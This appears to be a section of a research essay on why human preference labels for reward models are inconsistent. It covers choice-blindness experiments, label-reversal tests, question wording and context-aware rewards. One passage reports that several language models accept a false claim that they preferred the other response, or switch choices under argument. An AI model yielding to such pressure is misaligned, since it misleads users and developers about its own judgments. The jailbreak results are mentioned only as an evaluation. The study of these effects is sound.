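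The cheap option works in this example because each annotator sees 100 repeated items. PRISM has 68,371 ratings from 1,500 people, or about 46 each, so repeating 5% would give each person two or three repeats. That is far too few to score each participant's reliability, and reaching the recommended minimum of 15 would add about a third to the cost. But the total of about 3,400 repeats would be enough to measure how often people change their ratings of greetings, factual answers and political questions.

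## Swapped choices and reworded questions

A retest can show that an annotator's answer changed, but not whether the first answer reflected a preference. Psychologists have tested for such preferences by secretly swapping people's choices. A person picks one of two options, and the experimenter then presents the other option as the person's choice and asks for reasons. People often fail to notice, which psychologists call choice blindness. In the original experiment, which used pairs of faces, participants missed 87% of the swaps when they happened, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. The effect also occurs with moral opinions. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used a trick survey form that reversed two of each person's answers, and 69% of people missed at least one reversal.

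### Annotators who explain a choice they didn't make

Wu applied the method to preference labels. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. After some choices, a new page showed a single response and asked why the person had selected it. For four of the 20 pairs, this was the response they had rejected. Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 never did.

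Wu concludes that annotators' preferences depend on how developers ask for them. However, 91% is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong, because each swap came after the annotator had chosen, and ordinary annotation software doesn't swap responses. The result matters for training only if annotators who accept the response they didn't choose had no real reason for their first choice.

The written explanations suggest that many did have one. Language models sorted the explanations, and Wu checked the results. 34.5% of the explanations described the response the person had originally chosen, although a different one was on the screen. Another 21% described the response that replaced it, and 35.5% were too vague to match to either. Of the explanations that clearly described one response, 62% described the original choice.

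A better test is to ask people about the options again later. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) had 32 people choose the more attractive of two faces 20 times, and five times swapped the chosen face for the other one. Participants noticed 17% of the swaps. They rated every face separately later that day, and 25 of them rated the faces again about two weeks later. The table shows how much higher they rated the face they had really chosen than the other face, in standard deviations of their own ratings.

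| After choosing, the participant | Same day | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no explanation | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained the chosen face | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained the rejected face, after a swap | 0.38 | 0.55 |

People who explained why they had chosen a face they had actually rejected still preferred their original choice. If the choices had been arbitrary, they should have rated the two faces about equally. After two weeks, the swap had made no measurable difference. The few swaps they noticed can't account for the preference, because the gap on those pairs would have to exceed three standard deviations. People may have firmer tastes in faces than in chatbot responses, so Wu's annotators would need a similar follow-up.

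People also notice more swaps than they report. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), 41 people chose between photographs, and each person had eight choices swapped. They reported 56% of the swaps immediately. Afterwards, they picked out about 83% of the unreported ones from a sheet of all the pairs, and seldom picked a pair that had not been swapped. Their pupils had also widened during swaps they didn't report. Ten people never mentioned a swap during the task, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others found the photographs so similar that they didn't mind which one they had to explain, which fits the indifference reading.

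People who silently notice a swap remember what they chose, so their silence is poor evidence that the choice was arbitrary. Wu replies that silent detection makes no difference to training because annotation software records only clicks, but that would be right only if the software were mixing up responses.

Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found that people were less confident in swapped answers even when they didn't notice the swap. In *Depolarizing American voters*, people corrected 12% of the false answers in one experiment and 41% in another with a different set-up, possibly because the first used a magic trick, which participants had no reason to suspect. If so, the detection rate depends partly on how believable the swap is.

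Choice blindness is stronger evidence against trusting the explanations people write after choosing. About a fifth of the explanations in Wu's study praised features of a response the annotator had rejected. Developers who train on written reasons as well as choices should therefore not assume the reasons caused the choices.

Replacing people with language models introduces other problems. Wu told fifteen models, calmly and falsely, that they had preferred the other response. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. When the conversation contained the model's choice without its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. When Wu instead argued that the other response was much better, the median model switched its choice 91% of the time. A developer can avoid these failures by asking the model once and storing its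 answer, but that answer may still depend on how the question was worded.

### Reversing labels on purpose

Wu also reversed some of the labels in the same dataset and trained two reward models on the result, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (two billion). Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved DeBERTa's average reward margin, and reversing 32.6% halved Gemma's. The table shows that when few labels are reversed, DeBERTa's accuracy on unaltered test pairs reveals little of the effect.

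| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy, percentage points | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

Random reversals should have this effect, because they shrink margins without changing which response is favoured. In a perfectly fitted Bradley-Terry model, reversing 25% of the labels halves small margins, and large margins halve at a lower reversal rate. DeBERTa's result is compatible with this, but Gemma's is not, so the reversal rate that halves margins must also depend on how the model trains.

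A reward model with smaller margins is not necessarily worse, because if all the margins shrink by half, a developer can compensate by halving the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Changes in how the model ranks responses are harder to repair. As Wu reversed more labels, the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and response length also rose, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed.

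To test whether the damage affects which responses a model selects, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model picked the response it scored highest from the first one, the first two, and so on up to all 64, a method called best-of-N sampling. The clean reward model then scored the picks. Picking with the clean model raised the score by 0.335, and the gain shrank as Wu reversed more labels. With 50% reversed, the gain was practically zero, although the damaged model's own scores for its picks kept rising.

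The result at 50% is unsurprising, since labels reversed half the time contain no information about preferences. The clean model also had an advantage because the judge was trained on the same labels. Still, the experiment shows that when the same reward model chooses and scores the responses, a rising reward score is no evidence that they are better.

Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly eliminated the reward signal in both models, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model after the small-margin reversals, compared with 23% after the large-margin ones.

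Bradley-Terry would predict the opposite. Reversing every label on a pair that people split 55–45 is a small error because it changes the target only to 45–55, while reversing a 95–5 pair changes it to 5–95. Wu suggests that reward models learn mostly from close pairs. This is true of correct labels, whose gradient shrinks as the margin grows, but reversed labels on clear pairs produce the largest gradients. The finding needs to be replicated and explained before developers rely on it.

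It is also weak evidence about indifferent annotators. If they choose at random on the closest 30% of pairs, they reverse about half of those labels, or 15% of the dataset. Wu reversed all the labels on those pairs, which simulates annotators who reliably choose the worse response when the decision is close. A fairer simulation would replace the labels on close pairs with random ones.

### Changing only the question

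Asking the same question in two ways is a more direct test of the construction reading, and Wu's study did not include one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran such a test in the vehicle game described earlier, where people can judge a route by its points or by how good its decisions were. The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one of these standards.

The most forceful intervention showed people each path's value under the chosen standard. The second trained them to calculate that value themselves. The mildest changed the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", and the other groups read either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

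| Intervention | People per group | Answers, points standard | Answers, decisions standard | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the value | 39–43 | Moved (p < 0.01) | Moved (p < 0.01) | Better for both |
| Train people | 10 | Moved (p < 0.01) | Moved (p < 0.01) | Worse for points, better for decisions |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | 10 | Moved (p < 0.01) | No change | Better for both |
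| Change the question | 9 | Moved slightly (p < 0.05) | Not significant | Better for both |

The researchers judged the learned rewards by how often a vehicle trained on them performed almost perfectly. Rewording the question raised this rate for both standards, even though the answers changed only a little. Training people to count points changed their answers much more but made the learned rewards worse. The researchers attribute this to how hard it is to recover a reward function from the points in short routes. So answers that fit the assumed model better don't always produce a better reward model.

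A reworded question can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points so far. Instead, the question moved answers significantly towards the good-decisions standard.

These experiments used games with known scores and involved very small groups. There is even less evidence from text. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* surveyed 15 people and found that rewording two prompts shifted average harm ratings by 17.7 points. The size of the wording effect for chatbot responses has not yet been measured.

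### Two questions with opposite answers

Suppose the effect is large in the nursing example, where A is the encouraging response and B the cautious one. The same annotators choose A 80% of the time when asked which response would better help the user get started, and 30% of the time when asked which would better protect the user from a serious mistake. The developer suspects noise and sets ε to 0.2.

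| Probability of A | "Get started" question | "Costly mistake" question | Equal mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded share | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Label smoothing | 68% | 38% | 53% |
| Robust DPO correction | 100% | 17% | 58% |

The correction makes the model more confident in both answers, although they contradict each other. It discards the choices of the 20% who picked B under the first question, but those people may have been thinking of what the second question asks about. Smoothing reduces the conflict but makes each answer less accurate.

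Pooling the labels gives 55%, which looks like near-indifference, though the annotators were not indifferent under either question. The pooled figure also depends on how many labels the developer buys for each question. A wins 75% of the labels if 90% of them come from the first question, but 35% if 90% come from the second.

Retests would mislead a developer who doesn't record which question was asked each time. Two answers from the same annotator match 63% of the time on average when the question stays the same, and 38% of the time when it changes. If the developer picks a question at random each time, the answers match 50.5% of the time overall, so the annotator appears to be guessing.

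The 38% agreement is useful evidence because neither random errors nor random guessing can push agreement reliably below 50%. An annotator who has one stable preference and errs less than half the time under each wording will give matching answers more often than not. Agreement reliably below 50% therefore means that the wording changed which response the annotator favours. A smaller wording effect would leave agreement above 50%, so the developer would have to compare the shares under the two wordings directly to detect it.

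In Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, annotators answered two different questions. They chose the more helpful response for one part of the data and the less harmful one for the other. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trained reward models on each part and on both together. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response.

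| Training labels | Prefers the harmful response to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model is a compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness, which neither group of annotators was asked to make. Its accuracy on helpfulness is close to the helpfulness model's, but it scores the harmful response higher nearly seven times as often as the harmlessness model does.

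Siththaranjan's team use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the missing question or the annotator's identity or mood. Their reward models predict a range of scores for each response, like those described earlier, and pooling the two kinds of label widened the ranges. Choosing responses by the low end of the range reduced how often one such model preferred harmful responses from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. A developer can tell from a wide range that something is missing but not what it is, which a record of the question would already show.

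### Rewards that depend on the context

The simplest remedy is to store the question's wording with each label (soft labels also require this) and give it to the reward model as an input, along with the prompt and response. The model can then learn a share of 80% for one question and 30% for the other. Ordinary training is enough, since neither share needs correcting.

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, develop this idea for contexts in general, such as a user's profession or the purpose of an essay. Their approach first determines the context and then scores the response within it. When the context is uncertain, the overall reward is a weighted average:

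r(prompt, response) = Σ P(context | prompt) × r(prompt, context, response)

They prove that the error in the overall margin has an upper bound with two parts. Let m(c) be the true margin in context c and P(c) its true weight, and let m′(c) and P′(c) be the model's estimates. Then

error ≤ Σ P(c) |m(c) − m′(c)| + Σ |m′(c)| |P(c) − P′(c)|

The left-hand sum comes from errors in scoring responses within a context, and the right-hand sum from errors in estimating how likely each context is. In the nursing example, the margins are 1.39 and −0.85. With equal weights they average 0.27, which gives A a 57% chance. If a model has both margins exactly right but gives the first question a weight of 80%, the average is 0.94 and A's chance is 72%, so the whole error of 0.67 comes from the weights.

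To test whether models can use context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 10,000 matched cases in which one context favours response A and another favours response B. In one case, a student needs an essay on pineapple pizza, either for a nutrition class or for a business competition. Without the context, every model's accuracy was close to 50%, as the design requires. A seven-billion-parameter reward model reached 87% when the context stated the relevant criterion and 75% when it described a situation. After training on such cases, it reached 98% and 96%.

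A reward model may not use the context it is given. When told to give higher scores to bad responses, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model still preferred the originally better response 86.5% of the time on one benchmark. The model trained on matched cases did so 29.3% of the time.

Guessing the context is harder than using it. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, the trained model was 77.2% accurate without context and only 78.1% accurate with a context that GPT-4 guessed from the prompt and responses. Accuracy rose to 90.9% when GPT-4 could also see which response had won, but a real system wouldn't have that information. Recording the context during annotation is therefore much better than reconstructing it later.

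Context-dependent rewards can depend on the question and any background the developer provides, but not on an annotator's unrecorded mood or passing thoughts, such as worry about an unpaid bill. Repeating each wording on different days at least shows how much the labels still vary when the question stays the same.

### Separate criteria and time to think

Another remedy, already suggested for the PRISM ratings, is to replace one broad question with several narrow ones. Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, split 200 pairs of creative texts into two groups. Three annotators compared the texts in one group directly. In the other group, they scored the texts on match to the request, expressiveness, readability, richness of content and logic before choosing a winner. They agreed more on each criterion than on the direct comparisons, and scoring the criteria first also increased their agreement on the overall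 winner.

The experiment measured agreement between people and used different pairs for the two methods, so it doesn't show that individuals became more consistent. Higher agreement also doesn't prove that the answers are closer to what people want, because a list of criteria gives everybody the same things to think about, which would make even constructed preferences more alike.

Quan then built reward models with a separate component for each criterion and a small network to combine them. For role-playing conversations, this raised accuracy on overall preferences from 56% to 68%. The labels for individual criteria came from a language model, so part of the gain may reflect that model's judgment of quality.

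Rating each criterion separately lets the developer see what changed when an annotator's preference flips. Suppose an annotator rates Response A high for encouragement and low for financial caution both times, but picks a different winner the second time. The ratings are stable, and only the weight the annotator gives each criterion has changed. The developer can then let the user's request decide the weights.

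The criteria need to be concrete. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said they valued with how they later rated responses. People who prioritised a quality such as creativity tended to favour models that other participants saw as strong on it, but they didn't favour responses that scored higher on text measures designed to capture it. Features not mentioned in the survey, such as length and formatting, predicted ratings at least as well. Specific requests were more informative, since people who wrote that they wanted shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings.

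Developers can also give annotators time to deliberate. Wu recommends having them state their criteria before they choose, but did not test this. The face experiment suggests why the order matters. Explaining a choice afterwards widened the gap in ratings from 0.68 to 0.91 on the same day, but two weeks later the gap was about the same with or without an explanation. Asking for reasons after the choice may make a preference look firmer for a while without making it last. A developer who tries deliberation should retest the annotators weeks later and compare their results with those of annotators who chose quickly.

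Deliberation may also produce a different preference instead of revealing the original one. An annotator who spends ten minutes on the nursing question might think of childcare, pensions and the demand for nurses, and end up favouring B. Under the construction reading, those ten minutes of thought are one more context in which a preference is formed. The argument for giving the resulting preference extra weight is that the user is making a serious decision and would probably want advice that took those things into account. This argument is weaker when the user has asked for a joke.

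### Who chooses the context

All of these remedies give the developer a good deal of power. The developer can word the questions so that annotators favour A or B, and can reverse the result by weighting the contexts differently, without changing any labels. A critic could reasonably prefer to ask one neutral question, such as "Which response is better?", and let annotators decide what matters.

Even a neutral question depends on context, because each annotator supplies their own, and the developer can't inspect it. The final score therefore weights contexts according to the annotators' circumstances, which may differ from the users'. If most annotators are paid by the task and worry about money, the reward model will score cautious answers higher, even for users with ample savings.

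The best argument for averaging is that a chatbot often can't know the context either. Someone who asks about nursing may not mention savings, or say whether they want encouragement or a warning. One score then has to cover every situation, and a weighted average is a sensible way to set it. Suppose a third response, C, gives the first steps and also explains how to cover the lost income. Annotators prefer it to A and to B 70% of the time under both questions. Pooled training ranks C highest, which is right when the user's needs are unknown. A near-tie between A and B does no harm here, as long as nobody interprets it as indifference.

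Averaging people's choices can favor a response with a lower average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when training compares all responses equally often, pooling ranks them by their average chance of beating the others, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. This rule reflects how often people prefer a response but mostly ignores how much they care. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot could mention a grant for low-income students. If 80% of users find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to each, and the other 20% gain 10 each, the response with the grant has an average benefit of +1.2 but wins only 20% of comparisons. No method can always recover average benefits from choices alone, although pooling does rank responses correctly by average benefit when hidden context affects every response like the same kind of random noise.

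A developer who averages should therefore choose the weights deliberately. The weights could reflect how often users have each need, which a sample of real conversations could help estimate, and could be higher for situations where a bad answer would do more harm. A leading phrase or the order of two responses should not affect the average, because neither corresponds to any user's situation. When a user reveals the context, for example by mentioning three children and no savings, the reward model should use the score for that context instead of the average. People will still disagree about the weights, but they can recalculate the rewards with their own only if every label is stored with its question.
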